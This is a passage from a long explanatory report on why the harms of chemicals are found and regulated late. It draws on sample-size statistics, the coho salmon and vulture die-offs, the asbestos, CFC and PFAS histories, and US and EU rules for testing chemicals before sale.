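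Much of the delay came from waiting for these women to reach their forties. But researchers were following them largely because DES had already been linked to the rare cancer. If DES had caused only breast cancer, doctors in the 1990s would have seen slightly more cases of a disease they already saw every week.

### A small rise in a common disease

Suppose that 10% of people develop a certain disease, and that a new substance raises this to 10.2%. In a country of 50 million people, that is 100,000 extra patients. To detect the rise, researchers could compare a group of exposed people with an equally large group of unexposed people. The number needed in each group is approximately:

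n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of unexposed and exposed people who develop the disease. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With shares of 0.10 and 0.102, a study needs about 356,000 people in each group.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people the study needs. That number also depends heavily on how common the disease normally is. Each row below shows the same extra harm, 2 more patients per 1,000 people.

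| Share who normally develop the disease | Share among exposed people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.201% | about 4,000 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 43,000 |
| 10% | 10.2% | about 356,000 |
| 30% | 30.2% | about 826,000 |

Animal tests are far smaller. A standard cancer test uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. By the same formula, comparing 50 exposed animals with 50 unexposed ones could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 32%, but not a much smaller one. Testers partly make up for this by giving high doses, which works if a high dose causes more of the same harm that a low dose would cause over a lifetime.

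A larger study doesn't correct for any other differences between the groups. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of the disease. If 20% of the unexposed group smoke and 22.4% of the exposed group do, smoking alone would raise the exposed group's rate from 10% to 10.2%. Researchers can adjust for smoking if they have measured it well. To be confident in a difference this small, they would have to do the same for diet, income, age and every other cause that might differ between the groups.

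Once a substance has reached everyone, no unexposed group is left for comparison. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose imagined a country where everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there would find that lung cancer ran in families and conclude that it was a genetic disease, because smoking would not distinguish the sick from the healthy.

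PFAS come close to this situation, since scientists find them in human blood around the world. Researchers can still compare people with higher and lower blood levels of a substance. But if the less exposed group has half the exposure of the other, and harm is proportional to dose, researchers must distinguish a rate of 10.1% from one of 10.2%, which takes about 1.4 million people in each group.

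Researchers could compare a population's health before and after the substance arrived. Over thirty years, however, people's diets, ages and medical care also change, and doctors get better at diagnosis. A disease that became 2% more common over that time would not stand out. Communities near a polluted well or factory are often more informative, because their exposure is much higher than everyone else's and the effect may be large enough to see.

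### Effects outside the test plan

Even a large effect will go undetected if nobody tests for it. Bowles argues that regulators build their tests around past disasters, so a substance that does harm in a new way can pass. The pesticides Rachel Carson warned about in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* were damaging birds' reproduction, but her critics argued that chemicals with low short-term toxicity could not be wiping out birds.

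The octanol method of estimating bioaccumulation works for substances that collect in fat, but several of the best-known PFAS bind to proteins instead. Bowles notes that nobody expected such chemicals to build up along food chains.

Tests can also miss harm to species they don't include. Suppose that 5% of fish species are highly sensitive to some substance and that a laboratory tests three species at random. The chance that it picks no sensitive species is 86%. It would have to test 59 species to have a 95% chance of including at least one sensitive species. Laboratories do better if they know which species are likely to be sensitive, but in the next two cases they did not know.

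### The tyre additive that killed salmon

Tyre makers add a chemical called 6PPD to rubber to stop it cracking. Manufacturers have used 6PPD since about the 1950s or 1960s, according to a petition to EPA that the environmental law group Earthjustice wrote for three Native American tribes. 6PPD works by reacting with ozone in the air before the ozone can attack the rubber, so it was always going to form transformation products.

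From the 1990s, people restoring streams around Seattle noticed that adult coho salmon returning from the sea died within hours of rainstorms, before they could spawn. In some urban streams, 40% to 90% of the returning fish died. Researchers looked at disease, low oxygen, metals and hydrocarbons, but none explained the deaths. Runoff from busy roads killed coho in experiments, and so did water in which researchers had soaked tyre particles.

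That water contained more than 2,000 chemicals. Tian and colleagues (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, separated it into portions by chemical properties and tested each portion on young coho. They discarded the harmless portions and kept dividing and testing the lethal ones until only a few chemicals were left. They used non-target screening, which uses mass spectrometry to search a sample for unknown substances, without a preset list.

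One chemical dominated the last lethal portion, and its formula, C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, matched nothing on the usual lists of tyre ingredients. The team noticed that 6PPD, C₁₈H₂₄N₂, has the same numbers of carbon and nitrogen atoms. When they exposed 6PPD to ozone, they obtained the unknown chemical, now called 6PPD-quinone, and it killed coho in the same way as the runoff. They later estimated that about 0.1 micrograms per litre kills half of young coho within a day.

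A regulator who had asked for ordinary tests might still have approved 6PPD. Tests of the additive alone would have missed the quinone, and tests of the quinone on zebrafish or medaka, two common laboratory fish, would have missed its danger to coho. Hiki and colleagues (2021) found that the quinone did not kill either species, even at close to the highest concentration that would dissolve. Chum salmon, a close relative of coho, also survive the runoff. The coho deaths were discovered because large fish died quickly in city streams where people were watching. A chemical that made the same fish slightly less fertile could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

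Regulation has moved slowly since the cause was found. EPA granted the tribes' petition in 2023 and in December 2024 required manufacturers to submit unpublished safety studies, but it has no deadline for deciding on a ban. California made tyres containing 6PPD a priority for regulation in 2023. The state has since extended manufacturers' deadline for reporting on alternatives from August 2026 to October 2029, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *State and federal governments address 6PPD problem*.

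In Washington State, the Department of Ecology can restrict a chemical in a product only if a feasible alternative is available. Craig Manahan, a toxicologist there, told the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound in 2026 that every tyre on the market still contained 6PPD. State legislators proposed a ban that would take effect after nine years, but the bill died that year before the full House voted on it. Its supporters plan to try again in 2027.

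Caution about replacements is reasonable, because tyres that crack are dangerous and the obvious substitutes may be no safer for fish. Washington Department of Ecology's *6PPD Update* (2026) reports that two related additives, IPPD and 7PPD, also form quinones that kill coho at fairly low concentrations. The manufacturer Flexsys (2026) announced in August that it had narrowed its search to two molecules and that the US Geological Survey would test their toxicity independently.

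Fishing groups have sued 13 tyre companies under the Endangered Species Act. One company argued that it could no longer be liable because it had stopped making tyres in the United States in 2024. In its *Order re Sumitomo Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the company from the case because the claim also covered runoff from its tyres still on the road.

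At the trial in January 2026, he told the lawyers they needed "specific concentrations, at specific times with documented harms", according to Courthouse News' *Tire manufacturers fight accusations that toxic runoff harms fish* (2026). That standard is hard to meet for pollution that comes from millions of cars and peaks for a few hours during storms. The court had not ruled by mid-2026.

### The cattle drug that killed vultures

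Diclofenac is a painkiller that people have used since the 1970s. In the early 1990s, vets in South Asia began giving it to cattle, and they used it much more once cheap generic versions arrived. Farmers there often left dead cattle in the open for vultures to eat. Over the next decade and a half, the number of white-rumped vultures in India fell by more than 99%.

Researchers first suspected that an infection was killing the vultures. In *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, Oaks and colleagues (2004) found that most of the dead vultures they examined had died of kidney failure. Tests for viruses, bacteria, pesticides and metals did not explain the kidney failure. The team then asked local vets and drug sellers which livestock medicines could damage kidneys, and singled out diclofenac. They found it in all 25 birds they tested that had died of kidney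 failure, and in none of 13 that had died of other causes. When they fed vultures meat from animals treated with diclofenac, the vultures developed the same disease.

The drug does not need to persist for long to do this, because a vulture may eat an animal within days of the animal's last dose. Few carcasses have to contain it either. Green and colleagues (2004) calculated that a lethal dose in between 1 in 760 and 1 in 130 carcasses would explain the decline. A vulture that feeds every three days eats about 122 meals a year. If 1 carcass in 200 is lethal, the vulture's chance of surviving the year is 0.995^122, or 54%. An inspector who sampled 100 carcasses would have a 61% chance of finding no lethal ones.

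Checks on cattle and on meat for people would not have revealed that diclofenac kills vultures. Even a test on another vulture species might have missed the danger. Rattner and colleagues (2008) gave American turkey vultures more than 100 times the dose that kills half of the Asian birds and saw no sign of poisoning. To predict the collapse in vulture numbers, somebody would have had to realise that vultures ate treated cattle and then test one of the right species. India, Pakistan and Nepal banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, after researchers found that another painkiller, meloxicam, was safe for vultures.

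People suffered too, although the drug did not poison them. Without vultures, carcasses rotted in fields and rivers and fed growing numbers of dogs, which can spread rabies. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, compared Indian districts with habitat suitable for vultures to districts without it, before and after the birds disappeared. Human death rates rose by over 4% in the vulture districts relative to the others, or roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005.

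That estimate depends on the assumption that death rates in the two groups of districts would have followed similar paths if the vultures had survived. Frank and Sudarshan also used maps of suitable habitat, because nobody had counted the birds in every district. But they had a comparison group, since some districts had never had many vultures. If the birds had been equally common everywhere in India, the same deaths would have been much harder to distinguish from the effects of other changes in the country.

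## How regulators handled asbestos, CFCs and PFAS

Britain banned asbestos about 120 years after companies first sold it. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs about 66 years after sales began. No country has yet dealt with the whole PFAS family, which companies have sold since the 1940s. The delays had different causes. Public officials warned about asbestos early, but governments did little. For four decades nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. PFAS makers had signs of harm about thirty years before independent scientists widely studied the chemicals.

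| | Asbestos (UK) | CFCs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1879 | 1930s | 1940s |
| First evidence inside industry | By 1898, lung injuries among factory workers | None known before 1974 | 1960s and 1970s, company studies |
| First public evidence | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1974, a prediction by two chemists | 1980, fluorine compounds in workers' blood; about 2001, PFAS in wildlife and the general public |
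| First rule | 1931, limits on factory dust | 1978, US ban on use in aerosols | 2009, first global listing of one PFAS |
| Effective rule | 1999, ban | 1987 treaty; production ended in industrial countries by 1996 | None for the whole family |
| Damage in 2026 | People still fall ill from old exposures | Ozone is recovering slowly | PFAS are in blood, rain, soil and drinking water |

### Asbestos: early warnings and late bans

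Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Commercial mining of white asbestos began in Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Politicians received Deane's warning in an annual report. According to *Asbestos*, a history by Gee and Greenberg for the European Environment Agency, nobody refuted the warning, but officials ignored it.

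In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years and said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray added that the disease was now less likely to occur because factories took more trouble to control dust. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

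In 1930, Merewether, a government doctor, and Price, a factory inspector, published the first health survey of asbestos workers. They studied 363 workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. The true rate was probably higher, because the survey left out people who had become too ill to work.

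Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who often breathed more dust. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff reported that 339 of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis. He had found the workers through trade unions because a company had refused him access to its records.

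By then researchers had also linked asbestos to cancer. Doctors in several countries reported lung cancers among asbestos workers in the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany began compensating patients in 1943. In 1953 the British manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

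Five years later, Wagner and colleagues in South Africa described 47 patients with mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found that 45 had been exposed to asbestos, including some who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed enough to cause the disease, which appeared about 40 years later on average.

This latency made it easy to defend current practice. Factories gradually became less dusty, so a company could always argue that past dust levels had made its workers sick and that present levels were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 to 40 years, and by then the factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray made the argument in 1906, and researchers made a similar one about a Turner Brothers factory in 1964.

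As smoking spread, lung cancer became too common to be clear evidence of harm from asbestos. Later studies found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. The British government did not compensate workers for asbestos-related lung cancer until the 1980s, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, and the EU gave its members until 2005 to do the same. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that about 34,000 cases of disease would have been prevented if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts already accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. That is nearly two-thirds of the 52,600 cases the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030.

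In 1991, a US court overturned most of an earlier asbestos ban. EPA did not ban chrysotile, or white asbestos, until March 2024, when it was the only type that companies still imported. Some plants that use it to make chlorine have up to 12 years to switch. In 2025, the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan within weeks.

None of these bans removed the asbestos already in buildings or helped people who had already breathed it. In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto forecast about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the EU over the next 35 years, so by his estimate Europeans will still be dying of the disease into the early 2030s.

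### CFCs: a warning before anyone saw the damage

Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs in the 1930s because they hardly react with anything and are not acutely toxic, unlike the ammonia they replaced. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the air still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever made. They wanted to use the gases to trace air movement, and wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard", according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

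A year later, two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted what would happen to the gases. CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the world's ozone, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom could then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), passes it to a free oxygen atom and is left unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages living things.

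In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland recalled sending an advance copy of the CFC paper to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture there in 1974. Crutzen was already studying whether nitrogen oxides from planned fleets of supersonic aircraft would destroy ozone. In an interview, *Paul J. Crutzen* (Nobel Prize, 2000), he said that perhaps a handful of scientists had worked on the ozone layer before the controversy over those aircraft. The aircraft plans brought in much more money and many more researchers, who could then turn to CFCs.

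The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays from 1978, before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. Manufacturers had substitutes for that use, but other uses grew. World production stayed at about 1 million tons a year from 1974 to 1990, according to a 1995 article from the American Institute of Physics. At that rate, companies made roughly 13 million tons between the warning in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5% to 7%, and public interest in the problem faded.

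In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica in October 1984 was little more than half its level in the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explained that several conditions had to coincide. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two stable gases that do not attack ozone. But in the Antarctic winter the air cools below about −80 °C and ice particles form. The two gases react on the particles' surfaces to produce chlorine molecules, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Circling winds also bring down more reactive chlorine from higher altitudes. Within a few weeks almost all the ozone in the affected layer is gone.

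In this process, the rate of ozone destruction rises with the square of the chlorine monoxide (ClO) concentration. By Crutzen's figures, people had raised chlorine in the stratosphere to six times its natural level, which made the destruction 36 times as fast. For many years ClO grew by about 4% a year, so the rate of destruction grew by about 8% a year and doubled every nine years.

Governments had agreed in 1985 to share research on ozone, but their talks on limiting CFCs lacked real urgency until they learned of the ozone hole, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the award to Crutzen, Molina and Rowland. Researchers showed within about three years that CFCs had caused the hole. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on production. They later tightened it, and industrial countries had stopped making CFCs by 1996.

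The Montreal Protocol has worked, though slowly. Chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere peaked in 1993, according to *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015). In the paper's simulation of a world without the treaty, a deep ozone hole also opened over the Arctic. The paper projected that the Antarctic hole would disappear by about 2050, but a 2022 UN assessment put its recovery at around 2066.

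*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear ozone recovery in satellite measurements of the upper stratosphere from 2005 to 2019, but no statistically significant global recovery in the lower stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone.

Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years on average. At that rate, 55% to 74% of the CFCs in the air in 1996 would still be there in 2026. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also still leak CFCs, as *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* describes. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) concluded that the treaty had begun to heal the ozone hole but that unexpected new emissions, including some of CFC-11, were undermining it.

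### A lucky choice of coolant

The damage could have been much worse if manufacturers had used bromine instead of chlorine in their coolants. As far as anyone knew at the time, either element would have worked. Crutzen later pointed out that bromine is about 45 times as effective at destroying ozone, according to *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (Mother Jones, 2010). The article argues that if DuPont had chosen bromine, the ozone hole could have covered the globe by the 1970s, before scientists knew about the problem.

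By Crutzen's figures, people have added about 2,500 parts per trillion of chlorine to the stratosphere. Bromine is 45 times as strong, so by a rough calculation, about 56 parts per trillion of it would do similar damage. This comparison assumes that bromine coolants would have sold as widely as CFCs and reached the stratosphere as easily, which nobody can now check. But they could have sold much less widely and reached the stratosphere much less easily, and still done more harm.

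In the summary of a later lecture, listed in Open Polar's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, Crutzen wrote that mankind had been "very lucky". The companies that chose chlorine rather than bromine for their coolants did not know that they were avoiding a greater danger. With bromine, scientists and governments might have seen severe damage before they had a theory to explain it. It was also lucky that the aircraft controversy had already drawn chemists to the ozone layer, and that British scientists had measured ozone in Antarctica for many years without expecting a hole. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that the same institutions would catch the next global problem in time.

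### PFAS: evidence that stayed inside companies

Companies began making PFAS in the 1940s and used them in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foams because the chemicals resist heat, oil and water. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) presumed that some 65,000 existing chemicals, including PFAS already on the market, were safe, and it did not require companies to test them, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*.

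By then, according to Coria and colleagues, companies' internal studies from the 1960s and 1970s had recorded harmful effects in animals and workers. In the mid-1970s, researchers found unidentified fluorine compounds in the blood of workers at 3M, a major producer, and published the result in 1980. Most of the evidence of harm, however, remained unpublished. According to Legal Planet, 3M and DuPont spent years telling the public that the chemicals were biologically inert and posed no health risk.

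At least one outside scientist had seen part of the problem. Goldman, who studied how enzymes break carbon-fluorine bonds, found one that could remove the fluorine from a simple compound with a single fluorine atom, but not from a similar compound with three. In 1972 he warned that the growing use of such stable chemicals was "at least a potential threat to the environment" (quoted in Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026, *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*). But he had no measurements of PFAS in rivers or wildlife to show that the threat was real.

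According to Bowles, accurate measurements became possible only in the 1990s, with liquid chromatography–tandem mass spectrometry. Between 1999 and 2001, scientists used this technique to find PFOS, one of the most widely used PFAS, in stranded marine mammals and human blood. 3M withdrew from PFOS production in 2000. Lawsuits and regulators' inquiries in the early 2000s brought the companies' evidence to wider attention, and the number of independent studies grew rapidly.

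Regulators made rules for PFAS one chemical or small group at a time. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived pollutants, listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA (another widely used PFAS) in 2019 and a third group in 2022. PFOA was officially identified as a human carcinogen in 2024, 75 years after it became a commercial product. Arp and colleagues found that the number of patents mentioning PFOS kept rising after its listing, although patents for PFOA had recently begun to fall.

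Scheringer and colleagues cite four explanations that Foss Hansen and colleagues gave for the slow response. Authorities long relied on voluntary action by industry. They had no accepted way to apply findings about a few well-studied PFAS to the rest of the family. They also waited for proof of "significant risks", which may appear only after long and heavy use. By that time, manufacturers had used PFAS in so many products that the chemicals were difficult to replace.

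Legal Planet reports that about 97% of people in the United States now have PFAS in their blood and that about half of the country's tap water contains the chemicals. Arp and colleagues describe contamination of rain, soil and drinking water worldwide. In 2024 EPA set drinking-water limits for six of the roughly 15,000 PFAS. A year later it announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but intended to withdraw the other four. The EU is considering restricting PFAS as a group.

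### Where the time went

Each delay has three parts. The time to produce evidence runs from first commercial use until someone has evidence of harm, or a sound scientific reason to expect it. The time to publish runs from then until that concern becomes public. The time to act runs from publication until a rule ends most new production or use. No such rule covers the PFAS family as a whole, so the table uses PFOA and treats its 2019 listing as the end of the delay, although the listing allowed some exemptions.

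| | Asbestos (UK) | CFCs | PFOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce evidence | 19 years (1879–1898) | about 44 years (1930–1974) | about 21 years (1949–1970) |
| Time to publish | About a year or less | About a year or less | about 31 years (1970–2001) |
| Time to act | 101 years (1898–1999) | 22 years (1974–1996) | 18 years (2001–2019) |
| Total | 120 years | about 66 years | about 70 years |

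For asbestos, 84% of the delay was in acting on the evidence. For CFCs, two-thirds was in producing the evidence, and for PFOA the largest share, 44%, was in publishing it. A law forcing companies to publish their safety studies might have shortened the PFOA delay by decades, but it would not have helped with CFCs, because no company is known to have had a study to publish.

The results depend on which evidence counts. If the evidence on asbestos is dated to the 1930 survey instead of Deane's report, evidence took 51 years and action took 69. Dating it to the mesothelioma findings of 1960 changes these to 81 and 39 years. But governments did not need to know about mesothelioma to reduce the dust, and stricter measures against asbestosis from 1930 would have prevented many of the later cancers. The near-zero time to publish also has some exceptions. By 1949, for example, the industry had two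 unpublished American reports of extra cancers in mice that had breathed asbestos.

For PFOA, 1970 is only the middle of the period in which companies did their early studies. Secrecy also does not explain all of the 31 years, because outside scientists could not measure PFAS accurately before the 1990s. Still, if a company had published its animal studies in 1970, others would have had a reason to develop better measurement methods sooner.

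Guan and colleagues calculated how much earlier scientists could have detected ozone loss. They ran a climate and chemistry model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate the effect of pollution from natural variation. If today's satellites had been operating from 1950, they could have detected a loss in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957, 17 years before Molina and Rowland's prediction. Carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent widely used since the 1930s, caused most of that early loss. The satellites could have detected the loss over Antarctica in 1976, about nine years before Farman's team reported the hole.

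No such satellites existed in 1957, and the instruments also had to measure ozone at the right height. Between 1950 and 1960, the total ozone overhead varied naturally by at least twice as much as the loss. A network that measured only the total would have missed the loss, which had already begun higher in the atmosphere.

### Do producers always know first?

Coria and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence about chemicals tends to arrive in a fixed order. Companies study a substance early because they need to satisfy regulators, deal with sick workers or protect themselves from lawsuits. Academics usually start later because they study problems they can measure, get funding for and publish. Regulators therefore base their first decisions mainly on companies' evidence, and company-funded studies are more likely to favour the company. Independent evidence tends to arrive only after harm is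 visible.

PFAS fit this account well. Coria and colleagues add that the same pattern is repeating with the shorter PFAS molecules that replaced PFOS and PFOA. Independent scientists have studied the replacements much less, partly because many have no standard measurement method.

Asbestos, their other example, fits less well. They trace the early evidence to company records and workplace health investigations, but Gee and Greenberg show that government inspectors and a hospital doctor were among the first to warn of the danger. The evidence came from workplaces, and wider research followed only after many people had fallen ill. But the government's own inspectors had warned it from the start, so a shortage of independent evidence cannot explain why it waited until 1931 to regulate.

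Coria and colleagues do not discuss CFCs, where the first warning came from university chemists rather than companies. The chemists predicted the harm from theory, 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Companies were unlikely to discover the problem through their ordinary safety work because CFCs did not poison workers or laboratory animals.

The argument therefore works best for harms that show up in workers or test animals, where companies have the opportunity and a reason to look. Outsiders may be the first to find harm to a distant natural system, but only if somebody is already paying them to study it. One part of the argument does hold for CFCs. The United States banned some aerosols on the theory alone, but governments agreed on worldwide limits only after scientists had found visible damage.

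### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

Industrial countries took 22 years to stop making CFCs after public evidence of harm emerged, compared with 101 years for asbestos in Britain. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control supply by limiting production at relatively few factories. Thousands of building sites, shipyards and workshops used asbestos. PFAS are in a vast range of products, and manufacturers can respond to a limit on one PFAS by switching to another.

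Substitutes also made CFC controls cheaper. The United States regulated aerosols first because manufacturers could already replace the CFCs in them, and companies later developed new coolants. But a harmful material can stay in use even when substitutes exist. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes for most uses of asbestos were available by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos cartels worked to keep alternatives off the market. Asbestos was also cheap because its price did not include the cost of the disease it caused.

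The ozone hole gave governments a single, measurable sign of damage that they could all see. It also came back every spring, so researchers could test an explanation within a year. It took decades to find out whether a new dust limit protected asbestos workers. PFAS have no single measure of harm, because studies have linked them to several common health problems that also have other causes.

The rapid switch from CFCs caused new problems. The first replacements, HCFCs and HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments have since had to limit HFCs as well. Some of the newest coolants, known as HFOs, avoid most of that warming but break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent PFAS that falls with the rain and accumulates in water and soil. Scheringer and colleagues warn that its effects could be hard to reverse.

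## What must be tested before a substance is sold

Most laws that require a check before sale came after a disaster. Companies must now run years of tests on a new medicine or pesticide. For other new substances, the tests depend on the country and often on the yearly volume. US law requires no tests in advance, while the EU and China require more as volume rises. Japan's first tests check whether the substance breaks down and whether it builds up in fish. No country routinely tests industrial chemicals for harm that takes decades to appear.

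### Industrial chemicals in the United States

At least 90 days before it makes or imports a new industrial chemical, a company must send EPA a premanufacture notice giving the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume, uses, likely releases and disposal. The company must include any test data it already has, but it does not have to run new tests. According to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the agency clarified in December 2024 how much detail it expects, but a company only has to supply facts it knows or can reasonably find out. EPA may use a default value for anything the notice leaves out.

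GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported that EPA estimated only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The Environmental Defense Fund reported that 67% had no test data of any kind and more than 95% had no data on toxicity to wildlife. These figures predate the 2016 amendments to TSCA, so the shares may have changed. But companies still have little reason to test before they must. GAO found in 2005 that some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took more than a year.

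EPA's review has 13 steps, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Staff first check that the notice is complete, which starts the 90-day review period. Chemists then examine the substance's identity and properties, and engineers estimate how much will escape and how much workers will be exposed to. In a step called fate review, EPA considers how the chemical will move, change or accumulate in the environment. Other specialists assess the hazards to people and wildlife. Where they have no test results, they rely on data from similar chemicals and computer predictions.

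Fate review is the step most likely to catch a substance like PCBs, but it depends on estimates that can go out of date. After the review, a company can usually raise production or find new uses without notifying EPA again, unless an EPA rule requires it. If releases of a persistent substance grow tenfold, the amount that eventually builds up also grows tenfold.

EPA completed 2,267 reviews of full notices between June 2016 and 1 April 2025. It allowed 777 of the substances (34%) onto the market without restrictions and 1,001 (44%) with restrictions. Companies withdrew another 466 (21%). Some of these were probably refusals in practice, because companies often withdraw when they expect conditions they cannot accept. EPA blocked only 23, either outright or until the company supplied more information, and a federal appeals court later overturned nine of those orders.

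Unrestricted approval has become rare. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who now represents chemical companies, told the Senate that 89% of EPA's decisions in 2025 included restrictions. In the first half of 2026 EPA cleared only 13 submissions as unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, argued that EPA discourages testing by restricting nearly every chemical that is not of low hazard, however much data the company provides. He described a client that had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient less toxic to fish than competing ingredients. EPA restricted it even though the agency's own worst-case estimates showed no risk. The known processing site would have had to handle seven times the ingredient's entire annual production to exceed EPA's level of concern.

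Engler was speaking for an industry coalition, and he chose examples that favour his case. Still, if tests seldom change the outcome, companies will avoid paying for them. Restrictions may also be a poor substitute for data on delayed harm. A limit on discharges reduces exposure, but regulators still need data to know whether the chemical has a half-life of two months or twenty years.

The review usually takes far longer than 90 days. On 28 May 2026, 416 of the 453 notices under review had passed the deadline, according to the American Chemistry Council. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, and six said the delays gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. Engler blames EPA's reading of the law more than its budget, because the agency did not make more decisions after its funding rose in 2023. Congress extended EPA's authority to collect fees in September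 2026, so the agency avoided losing that income, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

### Tonnage tiers in the EU

Registration under REACH starts at 1 tonne a year. Each higher tier of yearly tonnage adds tests to those required for the tier below.

| Yearly volume per company | Main information added |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Skin and eye irritation, allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term poisoning, effects on water fleas and algae, a 28-day breakdown test |
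| 10 tonnes | A 28-day animal study, a first check for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 tonnes | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term effects on aquatic life, half-lives in water, soil and sediment, breakdown products, accumulation in fish |
| 1,000 tonnes | Further studies of reproduction and development, long-term effects on soil and sediment life, sometimes a cancer study |

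Companies can skip some of these tests if they have a good scientific reason, such as reliable data on a very similar substance. At 100 tonnes and above, they must get approval from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before starting the longer animal studies. They can sell the substance in the meantime.

The 28-day breakdown test at the lowest tier quickly identifies substances that microbes destroy easily, but it cannot show how persistent the others are. In 28 days, a substance with a half-life of 200 days would lose about 9% of its mass, and one with a half-life of 200 years would lose about 0.03%. Both would fail, and a company selling less than 10 tonnes a year would not normally have to find out which of the two its substance resembled.

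A substance with a half-life of 20 years, released at just under 10 tonnes a year, would eventually build up to almost 290 tonnes. From 10 tonnes a year, the company must assess in its safety report whether the substance is persistent, accumulates and is toxic. If the early results suggest that it has these properties, the company must investigate further or handle the substance as if it had them. Measuring the half-life is a standard requirement only from 100 tonnes a year.

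REACH counts each company's volume separately. Ten companies that each imported 0.9 tonnes of the same substance would bring in 9 tonnes a year without registering it.

Registration is also much quicker than a US review, because ECHA mainly checks that the file is complete. If the company hears nothing within three weeks, it can start selling. ECHA examines at least a fifth of the files in each tier more closely, but only later, so most substances go on sale before any official has judged the quality of their data. The EU gets more test results than the United States, but EPA decides on every substance that goes through full review.

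### Japan's law after the Kanemi poisoning

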